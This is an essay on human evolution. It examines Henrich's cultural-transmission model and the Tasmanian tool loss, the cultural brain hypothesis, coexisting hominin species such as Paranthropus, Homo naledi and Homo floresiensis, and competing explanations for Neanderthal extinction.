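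Sir John Franklin's two ships became trapped in ice near King William Island in 1846 during an expedition to the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men eventually died. Inuit, who had lived in the region for centuries, knew how to build snow houses, sew warm clothing and catch seals at their breathing holes.

The explorers were intelligent and motivated, but they could not work out in months or years what the local people had learned over many generations. These stories are not controlled experiments, however. More than a hundred men arriving at once may have been too many for the local game to feed, whatever they knew. The explorers and the local people also had the same kind of brain, so the stories show how much knowledge matters among humans, but not why humans have so much more of it than chimpanzees.

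### Tasmania and the number of learners

If people depend on inherited knowledge, a group might lose skills when it has too few people to learn from. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

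Henrich explains the loss with a version of the Price equation, in which skills spread because people copy them. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and a few are better than the original. The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be, and the next generation learns from that one. The average skill, z̄, therefore changes in each generation by

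Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, β measures how much the copies vary, and ε is a constant, about 0.577. The skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − ε)

Suppose a skill is hard to learn, with an α of 8 and a β of 1. With 5,000 learners, the skill improves by about 1.1 units per generation. With 800, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania, it declines by about 0.7. An easier skill, with an α of 5, still improves with 800 learners. This fits the archaeological evidence from Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while the more complicated bone tools vanished.

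Other researchers think Tasmanians gave up some practices because they no longer needed them. Greasing the skin may have protected people from the weather better than clothing, for example, and seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and kept their complex tools, including arrows that took 14 steps to make. It is also unclear whether Tasmanians ever fished much, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

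Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that, among ten island societies in Oceania, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. But studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link, and their tools seem to depend more on how risky their environment is. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues reject population size as a general explanation for changes in early human technology. In a 2013 laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups were better at preserving a complicated fishing-net design. Population size probably matters for some skills, but the equation assumes that every learner can find and copy the best expert, which is rarely true of people scattered over a large area.

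### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Culture may also have helped to make human brains large. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a computer simulation. It began with 50 groups of ten individuals, who had small brains and no knowledge. A larger brain could hold more knowledge, but the risk of death rose with the square of brain size. Knowledge reduced that risk, and groups with more knowledge could support more members. Individuals could learn by themselves or from others, and their tendency to do either could evolve. Each run lasted 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years of human evolution.

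In some runs, the process reinforced itself. Knowledge made larger brains a net advantage, larger brains held more knowledge, and larger groups gave everyone more people to learn from. Culture counted as cumulative when a typical individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

Most simulated species never developed cumulative culture and continued to learn mainly by themselves. When individuals started out learning alone, cumulative culture required nearly perfect copying. It was more likely when knowledge greatly improved survival and when reproduction was not concentrated in a few individuals. Ancestors had to be fairly good at solving problems by themselves, because copying helps only if somebody already knows something useful. These narrow conditions might explain why cumulative culture is so rare in nature.

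Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar feedback with a different model. The feedback was more likely when some of the copied behaviours helped individuals and others helped the whole group. Such simulations show that the process could work, but not that it happened. Muthukrishna's team, for example, assumed that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge saves lives.

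Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that even after the difficulty of giving birth limited brain size, knowledge could keep growing if people specialised in different skills and spent longer learning them.

### Cooperation and numbers

People can do more with their knowledge when they cooperate. A person with a spear can hunt deer, but a group with spears and a plan can kill a mammoth. Chimpanzees also hunt together, but they live in communities of a few dozen to around 200 and are usually hostile to outsiders. Humans trade with strangers and can organise millions of people through shared rules.

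Cooperation alone does not give a species the power humans have over other animals. Some ant colonies contain millions of workers that raise young, build nests and even farm fungus together. But ants' methods change mainly through genetic evolution, so a colony can't improve its farming within a few generations as people can. Large numbers aren't enough either, since Antarctic krill far outnumber people but have no such power.

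In humans, population growth is both a result and a cause of knowledge. Farming fed more people, and more people made more inventions. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 by comparing regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. The pattern fits the theory, but the larger regions also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

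### Culture depends on minds

The main objection to Henrich's account is that cumulative culture needs an unusual mind. Chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years and pass on some skills, such as cracking nuts with stones, but little of what they learn seems to build up. Steven Pinker argues that humans succeed by combining language, cooperation and reasoning about cause and effect, and that these three evolved together. On this view, culture is one product of human intelligence.

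Apes raised by people provide the best evidence for this objection. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising in Nevada in 1966, learned about 130 signs from American Sign Language. But no ape raised this way has acquired anything close to the language or skills of a human child, despite having access to human culture.

Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language when new schools brought them together from the late 1970s. They created one, and younger children made its grammar more complex within a few years. Human children can therefore build an important part of culture even when they inherit very little of it, though the Nicaraguan children did grow up among people who used gestures and tools.

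Other animals may differ from humans only in degree. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box that untrained bees never solved alone. Some untrained bees then learned the solution from the trained ones. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result in chimpanzees that year. Humans are therefore not the only animals that can learn from others what is too hard to invent alone, but in both experiments people had to train the first animals.

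A difference in degree could still have large effects. In Henrich's equation, the number of learners a skill needs rises exponentially with α, the amount a typical copy loses. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 9 needs about 4,550 learners, but one with an α of 7 needs about 620. A species that became slightly better at copying could therefore start to accumulate skills it had always lost before, even if its groups stayed the same size.

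Some researchers believe that the change in human minds was larger and more recent. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that *Homo sapiens* alone breaks experience into mental symbols and recombines them to imagine how the world might be. It attributes human planning, the disappearance of other hominins and humanity's impact on the planet to this ability, which could explain why humans became dominant so long after their brains grew large. But symbolic thought doesn't fossilise, so researchers have to infer it from art, ornaments and tools. People might instead have begun to make these because their knowledge or numbers had grown.

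### Evidence that could settle the question

The best test would be to date the last major change in human mental ability. If it came shortly before people spread across the world, it could explain their sudden success. If it came much earlier, something else must explain the delay.

Genetic evidence favours the earlier date. The ancestors of southern Africa's Khoe-San peoples began to separate from those of most other living people more than 200,000 years ago. All living populations have full language and can learn one another's technologies, so their shared ancestors probably had these abilities already. This argument is not conclusive, because the populations continued to interbreed and a useful gene could have spread between them later.

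Skull shape gives some support to the later date. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that early *Homo sapiens* brains were as large as modern ones but longer and less round. They reached their present shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the rounder shape changed how people thought.

Between about 77,000 and 59,000 years ago, people in southern Africa made shell beads and fine stone points and blades, and engraved patterns on ochre and ostrich eggshell. Several of these practices then disappeared for thousands of years. A genetic improvement in thinking would be unlikely to come and go like this, but small groups could easily lose a skill when its experts died. Neanderthals seem to have made some ornaments too, which would be surprising if only *Homo sapiens* could think in symbols.

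This evidence suggests that humans had the mental capacity for cumulative culture long before that culture made them powerful. Differences in mental ability help explain why people rather than chimpanzees have logging roads and guns, but not why people have gained so much power in the past 100,000 years.

Russell's premise that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence is therefore incomplete. If Henrich is right, an exceptionally intelligent animal with nobody to learn from would have little more power than a lost explorer. The objection could also be right, because culture can turn a small difference between minds into a very large difference in power. A modest advantage in learning could then eventually give one species control over another, even if its members showed little sign of that power for 200,000 years.

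## How early hominin species coexisted and died out

Hominin species with very different brain sizes often lived at the same time. They are a better test than gorillas of the claim that the smarter species always wins, because they all walked upright and several probably made stone tools. If a larger brain reliably allowed one hominin to displace another, smaller-brained species should have vanished soon after larger-brained ones appeared, but at least three did not. The brain volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

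| Small-brained species | Average brain volume | Dates of known fossils | Larger-brained hominins alive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paranthropus boisei*, eastern Africa | 508 cc (6 skulls) | 2.3–1.3 million years ago | *Homo habilis*, 609 cc, and early African *Homo erectus*, 825 cc |
| *Homo naledi*, South Africa | 512 cc (2 skulls) | About 335,000–236,000 years ago | Early *Homo sapiens* and close relatives, about 1,200–1,500 cc |
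| *Homo floresiensis*, Indonesia | 426 cc (1 skull) | About 700,000 years ago, and 100,000–50,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens*, about 1,500 cc, elsewhere in the region |

All three species had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, which averages 405 cc. Neurons can't be counted from a fossil skull, and brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence, but twofold or threefold differences in volume probably mattered.

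### Paranthropus and early Homo

*Paranthropus boisei* had enormous molars and powerful chewing muscles. The carbon in its teeth shows that it ate mainly grasses and sedges, or plants with similar chemistry, while early *Homo* had a more varied diet. *First Partial Skeleton of a 1.34-Million-Year-Old Paranthropus boisei* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Pickering and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the last known individuals, from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania.

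*P. boisei* lived alongside species of *Homo* for about a million years. At first their brains differed little in size, and some *Homo habilis* skulls fall within the range of *P. boisei*. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had a brain about 60% larger than that of *P. boisei*. The two species then shared eastern Africa for about 600,000 years, or 30,000 generations of 20 years each. If *H. erectus* had increased relative to *P. boisei* by just 0.1% per generation, the ratio of their numbers would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. *P. boisei* must therefore have lived in a way that gave *H. erectus* no steady advantage over it.

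Bones alone can't show that two hominin species met, because the deposits that contain them built up over thousands of years. Footprints can form and be buried within days. *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2024) describes a muddy lakeshore at Koobi Fora in Kenya where four hominins walked about 1.5 million years ago. One left a continuous trail, and the other three left single prints. Storks, antelope relatives and horse relatives crossed the same mud.

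The team compared how arched the prints were. When modern people sink deeper into mud, their footprints become more arched because of how the foot rolls from heel to toe. Two of the single prints fitted this pattern. The prints in the trail were much flatter than a modern person's would be at that depth, and the angle of the big toe varied more from step to step. Hatala and colleagues attributed the single prints to *H. erectus* and the trail to *P. boisei*. They found the same two kinds of print at other sites nearby, spread over about 200,000 years.

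Prints that the same group described two years later make this attribution less certain. *Insights into hominin body size, locomotion, and behavior from Early Pleistocene trackways* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2026) reports tracks from about 1.43 million years ago that have the flatter shape but come from individuals larger than any known *P. boisei* skeleton. Either *P. boisei* grew larger than previously thought, or *H. erectus* made both kinds of print. If *H. erectus* made both, the prints would no longer be evidence that the two species were in the same place within days of each other. The bones in the lakeshore sediments there would still show that both used the habitat, since *Homo* and *Paranthropus* appear in roughly equal numbers.

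Hatala and colleagues (2024) suggest that *Homo erectus* and *Paranthropus boisei* competed little at first because they ate different things. They would then be like two species of mouse that share a field but eat partly different seeds.

### The end of Paranthropus

In 1964, Louis Leakey and colleagues suggested that *P. boisei* had been a victim of *Homo habilis*. Later researchers proposed that stone tools had given *Homo* the advantage. Quinn and Lepre doubt this explanation in *Contracting eastern African C4 grasslands during the extinction of Paranthropus boisei* (2021), because *Homo* and *P. boisei* had different diets and *Paranthropus* may have made tools too.

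Quinn and Lepre wanted to know why *P. boisei*, a grass-eater, died out when grassland was so widespread. They analysed carbon in 53 mineral nodules from ancient soils in Kenya's Turkana Basin, because tropical grasses and trees leave different chemical signatures in soil. These and earlier measurements from eastern Africa showed that grassland shrank for a time, starting about 1.3 million years ago, and that tree cover peaked about a million years ago. Quinn and Lepre propose that *P. boisei* lost the competition for the remaining grass to ruminants, the group that includes antelope and cattle. A large baboon, *Theropithecus oswaldi*, may also have had an advantage because it could eat other foods. If they are right, *P. boisei* lost to animals that were probably no more intelligent.

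The timing fits well only if *P. boisei* survived long after its last known fossils. The loss of grassland is clear in the Turkana Basin and Ethiopia's Awash valley but not at Olduvai, where *P. boisei* also lived. However, only 12 samples from Olduvai cover the period. *Homo* may also have contributed to the extinction. After about 1.65 million years ago, the carbon in its teeth became slightly more like that of *P. boisei*, perhaps because *Homo* was eating more grazing animals or because some groups were eating the same plants as *P. boisei*. Even if *Homo* did contribute, the extinction took hundreds of thousands of years.

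### Homo naledi

In 2013, cavers found the remains of at least 15 individuals of an unknown species in South Africa's Rising Star cave system. The species, *Homo naledi*, had feet and legs much like a modern person's, but its brain was about a third the size. In *The age of Homo naledi and associated sediments in the Rising Star*, Dirks, Roberts and colleagues (2017) dated the fossils to between 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, much more recent than the roughly two million years that such a small brain might suggest.

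According to *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* (Berger, Hawks and colleagues, 2017), the *H. naledi* lineage split from that of other known hominins more than 900,000 years ago. It therefore survived for over half a million years while larger-brained hominins also lived in Africa. A skull from one of these larger-brained hominins was found at Florisbad, a few hundred kilometres from Rising Star, and dates to about 259,000 years ago. That date comes from a single tooth, which researchers assume belonged to the skull.

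The idea that the smarter species wins is in one way harder to reconcile with *H. naledi* than with *P. boisei*. *P. boisei* had a specialised diet, but Berger and colleagues infer from the legs, feet and teeth of *H. naledi* that it used its environment much as *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens* did. However, nobody has found *H. naledi* in the same deposit as a larger-brained species, so the two may have lived in different areas. Nobody knows when it died out, because all its known fossils come from one cave system.

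### Homo floresiensis

*Homo floresiensis*, nicknamed the hobbit, stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* traces it to *H. erectus* that reached the island between 1.27 and 1 million years ago, perhaps on floating debris, and became much smaller within about 300,000 years. If so, its brain shrank to less than half the *H. erectus* average, yet the lineage lasted about a million years. Its ancestry is disputed, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* treats neither *H. floresiensis* nor *H. naledi* as a true member of *Homo*.

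The hobbits may have managed without fire or big-game hunting. Randolph (2026), in *Ancient 'hobbits' feasted on Komodo dragons' leftovers*, describes a study that compared marks on the bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, with marks that Komodo dragons at a zoo left on goat carcasses. The researchers concluded that the dragons ate the *Stegodon* first and the hobbits scavenged what was left. They also found no burns on about 4,500 rodent bones from the hobbits' cave. The anthropologist Dean Falk, who was not involved in the study, pointed out that hobbits might have killed *Stegodon* without cutting through to the bone.

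Deep water kept most other hominins away from Flores, so the hobbits' long survival there shows that a small-brained hominin could support itself, but not that it could survive competition with a larger-brained one. The hobbits disappeared about 50,000 years ago, when *H. sapiens* was spreading through the region.

It is unclear whether the hobbits died out before or after modern humans reached Flores. Randolph writes that they died out afterwards, but the University of Wollongong's *Severe drought linked to the decline of the hobbits 61,000 years ago* dates their fossils to before the earliest evidence of modern humans on the island. It describes a study of cave stalagmites showing that summer rainfall fell to about half its modern level between 61,000 and 55,000 years ago, as *Stegodon* declined. Mike Gagan, who led the study, suggests that the hobbits left their cave in search of water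 and prey, and may have met modern humans elsewhere on the island. Drought would explain why they abandoned the cave, but it may not have been enough to drive them extinct, since they had survived a million years of changing climate.

### How the number of species affects new species and extinctions

Individual cases like these can't show whether competition generally shaped which hominins arose and died out. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) looks for signs of competition by testing whether the rates of speciation and extinction changed with the number of species already alive, a pattern called diversity dependence. When the first finches reached the Galápagos, for example, many niches were empty and new species could form easily. As finches filled the niches, a new species had less chance of establishing itself. Biologists therefore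 expect speciation to slow and extinction to speed up as species accumulate, and they often find this in vertebrates.

To count how many species were alive at once, van Holstein and Foley needed to know when each one appeared and died out. The known fossils of a species almost never include its first or last members. According to the University of Cambridge, van Holstein collected about 385 dated finds and used a statistical model to estimate when 17 species appeared and died out. The model accounts for how often each species left fossils. A species that left one every 10,000 years on average is unlikely to have lived for 200,000 years before its first known fossil, but a species that left one every 200,000 years could easily have done so. The model also accounts for fossils surviving better in some conditions than in others.

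Under the new dates, more species overlapped in time. In the model, *Australopithecus anamensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton Lucy, lived at the same time for about half a million years. This suggests that one branched off from the other, whereas many researchers had thought that *A. anamensis* slowly turned into *A. afarensis*.

Van Holstein and Foley then tested whether speciation and extinction rates rose or fell with the number of species. They also checked the speciation results using a hominin family tree.

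| Group | Speciation as species accumulated | Extinction as species accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from competition | Slows | Speeds up |
| All hominins | Slowed | No correlation |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | Slowed, but did not quite reach a limit | No correlation |
| *Homo* | Sped up | Slowed |

The early groups probably followed the usual pattern of speciation because they entered new niches in the usual way, by evolving different bodies. A hominin that evolves larger teeth can eat tougher food, but this takes a long time, and the niche will already be occupied when the next species evolves. The early groups' extinctions fit the usual pattern less well. The University of Cambridge says that extinctions increased once speciation levelled off, but van Holstein and Foley found no correlation between extinction and the number of species in these groups. They take this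 as a sign that climate mattered more for extinction than for speciation.

The pattern in *Homo* was the reverse of what competition normally produces. The closest parallel van Holstein found was among island beetles. Nautilus' *The Last Hominin Standing* (2024) gives two possible explanations. Competition may have pushed populations to use tools and fire to obtain new kinds of food, which created new niches much faster than evolving new teeth would. Or it may have pushed them into new regions, where they adapted to local conditions and became separate species.

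Both explanations came after the result, which is based on a small number of species. The result could also partly reflect how researchers classify fossils. Recent *Homo* fossils are more plentiful than older ones and have attracted more attention, so researchers may have divided them into species more finely. This would make speciation seem to accelerate as the number of species grew, and a model that corrects for missing fossils can't correct for it.

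### Whether Homo sapiens removed the others

Van Holstein suggests that technology eventually produced *H. sapiens*, a generalist flexible enough to live in almost every niche, and that competition with it may have contributed to the extinction of all other *Homo* species. This is a possible interpretation of the pattern, but the correlations do not test it because they relate extinction to the number of species alive, not to whether *H. sapiens* was one of them.

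For most of the history of *Homo*, extinction became less frequent when more of its species were alive, the opposite of what we would expect if they had generally eliminated one another. *H. sapiens* could still have been an exception, displacing other hominins because of something that earlier large-brained species lacked. That would fit the evidence that accumulated knowledge gave people much of their power. Nautilus also mentions that disease, natural disasters or changes in climate may have killed the other species, and that *H. sapiens* may have survived by luck.

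### The case for climate

*Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) argues that climate was the main cause of extinction. The researchers combined 2,754 age estimates from fossil and archaeological sites with a simulation of past temperature, rainfall and plant growth. They divided the record of each of six *Homo* species into periods and compared the climates the species lived in during each period with all the climates it ever lived in. An overlap of 1 means the species experienced its full range of climates in that period, and a value near 0 means it experienced very little of that range.

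The overlap fell sharply in the last period of three species: *H. erectus*, the Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that may have been the Neanderthals' ancestor. It did not fall for *H. sapiens*, or for two early African species that probably evolved into later ones instead of dying out. Raia and colleagues also estimated how vulnerable each species was to the last change in climate it faced, and all three extinct species were more vulnerable than *H. sapiens*.

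A rival could produce the same pattern by confining a species to a small area with few climates, so Raia's team checked how much land each species occupied. Only *H. erectus* had an unusually small range just before it died out, and its range had already shrunk in an earlier period. The last known *H. erectus* lived on Java about 112,000 years ago, some 50,000 years before *H. sapiens* arrived there. Raia and colleagues think competition with *H. sapiens* probably contributed to only one of the extinctions, that of the Neanderthals.

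The evidence is weakest for *H. heidelbergensis*. Raia and colleagues counted two Chinese skulls, from Dali and Jinniushan, among its last members, and found that its range was largest in its final period. Many researchers now group those skulls with one from Harbin, which a team identified in 2025 as Denisovan, a different kind of hominin. Excluding them would change the estimates of *H. heidelbergensis*'s range and climates. Raia and colleagues left out *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* because their fossils come from too few places, and *P. boisei* because the study covered only *Homo*.

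### Gaps in the fossil record

A few fossils can give a very misleading idea of when a species lived. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives a formula for how far a lineage's true origin might lie before its first fossil. If fossils form at random times and at a steady rate, it works equally well for the time between the last fossil and extinction:

gap = R × [(1 − C)^(−1/(n−1)) − 1]

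In this formula, R is the time between the oldest and youngest fossils, n is the number of places or layers where fossils occur, and C is the level of confidence. If a species' fossils span a million years and come from 50 places or layers, we can be 95% confident that it died out within about 63,000 years of the youngest fossil. With ten places or layers, the limit is about 395,000 years, and with five it is more than a million. The formula cannot be used for a species found in only one.

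This weakens part of the case for climate. Raia's main analysis of *H. erectus* used 61 finds. If they span about 1.5 million years, then under the formula the species could have survived for up to 77,000 years after its last known fossil, long enough to meet *H. sapiens* on Java. The fossils do not rule this out, though it is not the most likely outcome.

Researchers also disagree about how many species there were. Raia's team combined *Homo habilis* with *Homo rudolfensis*, though others keep them separate, and its results held up when it tried other groupings. Some researchers think that all early *Homo* belonged to one variable species, while *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that researchers recognise too few species because they have long imagined human evolution as a single line. The disagreement matters a great deal for van Holstein and Foley's analysis, which depends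 on counting species.

New finds can also change the count of hominin species. Berger and colleagues list only a handful of African hominin skulls from between 780,000 and 200,000 years ago, and before 2013 nobody suspected that *H. naledi* existed. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* mentions another small hominin, *Homo luzonensis*, which lived in the Philippines about 67,000 years ago. Researchers named it only in 2019.

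Gaps in the fossil record usually make species seem to have overlapped for less time than they did, which strengthens the evidence that small-brained hominins coexisted with larger-brained ones. But the gaps also make it much harder to tell why a species died out, because that depends on whether it disappeared before or after a rival arrived. Neanderthals have by far the best record of any extinct hominin, with 1,361 finds in Raia's main analysis, over twenty times as many as *H. erectus*.

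## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

The Neanderthals are the best-documented case of one kind of human replaced by another. Unlike *Homo naledi* and the hobbits, they had brains about as large as those of the modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) who replaced them. Many researchers have looked for something modern humans did better, while others have built models in which Neanderthals disappear even though they equal modern humans in every respect.

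### The basic facts

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). Their brains averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,500 cc, about the same as those of modern humans at the time.

Neanderthals lived from Spain to Siberia, but there were never many of them. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and Anna Degioanni estimated a total population of between 5,000 and 70,000.

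Modern humans reached northwestern Europe about 47,000 years ago, so the two groups shared the continent for around 7,000 years. Other estimates range from about 5,000 to 15,000 years. The longest, 10,000 to 15,000 years, comes from *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) and includes the Levant, the region along the eastern Mediterranean. In some places the two groups may never have met. Radiocarbon dates from Belgium, for instance, suggest that Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived.

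Modern humans had left Africa before. They lived in the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, and a skull from Apidima Cave in Greece may place them in Europe about 210,000 years ago. Those early populations died out, and Neanderthals later lived in parts of the Levant that modern humans had occupied.

Neanderthals did not vanish completely, because some had children with modern humans. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Geneticists have sequenced 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago, and all had Neanderthal ancestry. Four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

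### Evidence of a difference in intelligence

In 2014, the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the supposed signs that Neanderthals were inferior, such as a narrow diet, simple weapons and a lack of symbols. They concluded that the archaeological record did not support these claims. Many researchers had compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived thousands of years later and had inherited more techniques. A fairer comparison is with modern humans of the same period. Kolodny and Feldman note that in the Levant, the two groups' tools were indistinguishable shortly before modern humans replaced Neanderthals. In 2016, Thomas Wynn and colleagues responded to such arguments by saying that Neanderthals could have been intelligent and still have thought differently from modern humans.

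Genetics has not settled whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues studied TKTL1, a gene whose usual modern human version differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In the developing brains of mice and ferrets, the modern version increased the number of cells that produce neurons. The team suggested that modern humans had more neurons than Neanderthals at the front of the brain. Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Even if the effect on neurons is real, experiments on embryos and laboratory tissue cannot show how well an adult Neanderthal could reason or learn.

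A small difference in intelligence therefore remains possible. A large one is harder to reconcile with the tools.

### How large an advantage would have been enough

Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals with only a small advantage. Suppose they started as 1% of the people in Europe, and that the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grew by a fraction s in each generation. To reach 99% of the population, the ratio had to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The number of generations, t, is therefore:

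t = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s)

With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01), this takes about 924 generations, or 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

| Advantage per generation | Time to go from 1% to 99% of the population |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 230,000 years |
| 1% | 23,000 years |
| 2% | 11,600 years |
| 5% | 4,700 years |
| 10% | 2,400 years |

If the two populations overlapped for 7,000 years, or 280 generations, modern humans would have needed a reproductive advantage of about 3.3%. If the average Neanderthal woman raised two children to adulthood, the average modern human woman would have had to raise about 2.07, a difference nobody living at the time would have noticed.

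An advantage of this size could come from better reasoning, warmer clothing, fewer infant deaths or friendlier relations with neighbouring groups, so the speed of the replacement is not evidence of a large difference in intelligence. The calculation is rough because it treats Europe as a single mixed population and ignores chance.

### Competition for the same land

In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) tested whether climate could explain the Neanderthals' final retreat. They matched dated archaeological sites to climate simulations and used a computer program to estimate the conditions in which Neanderthals and modern humans each lived. They did this for a mostly mild period from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, the severe cold phase that followed, and another mild period from 38,600 to 36,500 years ago.

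The team then estimated where Neanderthals could have lived in the last period if they had tolerated the same conditions as in the cold phase. This area was larger than the one they actually occupied. Their range shrank to the Mediterranean regions as modern humans spread across most of central and southern Europe.

Banks and colleagues inferred competition, which the model does not include, because the climate could not explain the Neanderthals' retreat and modern humans were expanding at the same time. They also assumed that the style of the tools at a site shows which group lived there.

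The evidence for the crucial step is weak. Only five Neanderthal sites represent the last period, and the model's predictions for them were not significant at the usual 5% level in any of three statistical tests (p = 0.06 to 0.14). Most researchers now think that Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, before that period began. Some still argue that they survived longer in southern Spain, and *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, a 2020 review, dates the last Neanderthals there to about 36,000 years ago.

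Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added each group's level of culture to the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. In their model, a larger population can maintain more culture, and more culture supports a larger population. They assumed that modern humans began with a higher level of culture or a greater ability to learn, and found that a small group of them could then displace a larger Neanderthal population. This could happen even if the two groups were equally intelligent, provided that the initial difference in culture was large enough.

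The model does not explain where the initial difference came from, or why Neanderthals, who were close enough to modern humans to have children with them, did not copy their techniques. Some archaeologists think they did copy them. The Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking from France and northern Spain, has features once thought unique to modern humans, but researchers disagree about who made it.

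If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* competed for food, the supply of prey should have affected how long they could live side by side. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, a 2023 study, reports that coexistence depended on how many plant-eating animals the land could support.

### Small populations

Neanderthals might have died out without any competition. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people without modern humans. They took birth and death rates from studies of recent hunter-gatherers and other modern populations, so the simulated Neanderthals were not inferior to modern humans. They ran ten 10,000-year simulations for each set of conditions.

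Inbreeding threatened only the populations of 50. A much greater danger was the Allee effect, in which individuals reproduce less when their population is small. Women in a sparse population may struggle to find a partner, for example, or have fewer relatives to help with children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the share of women who give birth in a year as:

share = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

In the simulations, A is the strength of the Allee effect, which lowers the birth rate in small populations. If A is zero, each woman gives birth about every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowers the share of women who give birth each year to about 0.25, or one birth per woman every four years. With A at that value, all ten simulated populations died out. Four years is an ordinary interval among recent hunter-gatherers, whose averages range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

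Nobody has measured A in Neanderthals, which weakens this explanation. They also survived for almost 400,000 years despite their small numbers. If they had a 10% chance of dying out in every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 390,000 years would have been 0.9^39, or less than 2%. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if they died out by chance just after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction without competing, by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

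In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) simulated how much a stable Neanderthal population would have to change to disappear. Reducing the fertility of young first-time mothers by about 3% raised the risk of extinction from 26% to 53%. A reduction of 8% raised it to 93%, with extinction taking about 4,800 years on average. The team counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, although by some estimates there were only about 5,000 Neanderthals to begin with. Their stable population was also too likely to die out to be consistent with the Neanderthals' survival for nearly 400,000 years.

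### Inbreeding and harmful mutations

Small populations can also decline genetically, because natural selection removes harmful mutations from them less effectively. Relatives are also more likely to have children together, and those children are more likely to inherit the same harmful mutation from both parents. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, a 2019 study, interprets unusual bones from a Spanish cave as support for the idea that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

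Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested this idea with DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. They obtained a particularly complete genome from a woman who lived at Goyet in Belgium about 45,000 years ago. If her parents had been close relatives, she would have had many long stretches of DNA that were identical on both copies of a chromosome. She did not have them, unlike Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia.

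The team also compared harmful mutations in early and late Neanderthals using three measures, and none showed a significant increase. Two were fairly close to significance, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.08, and there are still few high-quality Neanderthal genomes. But the results count against the idea that Neanderthals slowly deteriorated until they could no longer survive.

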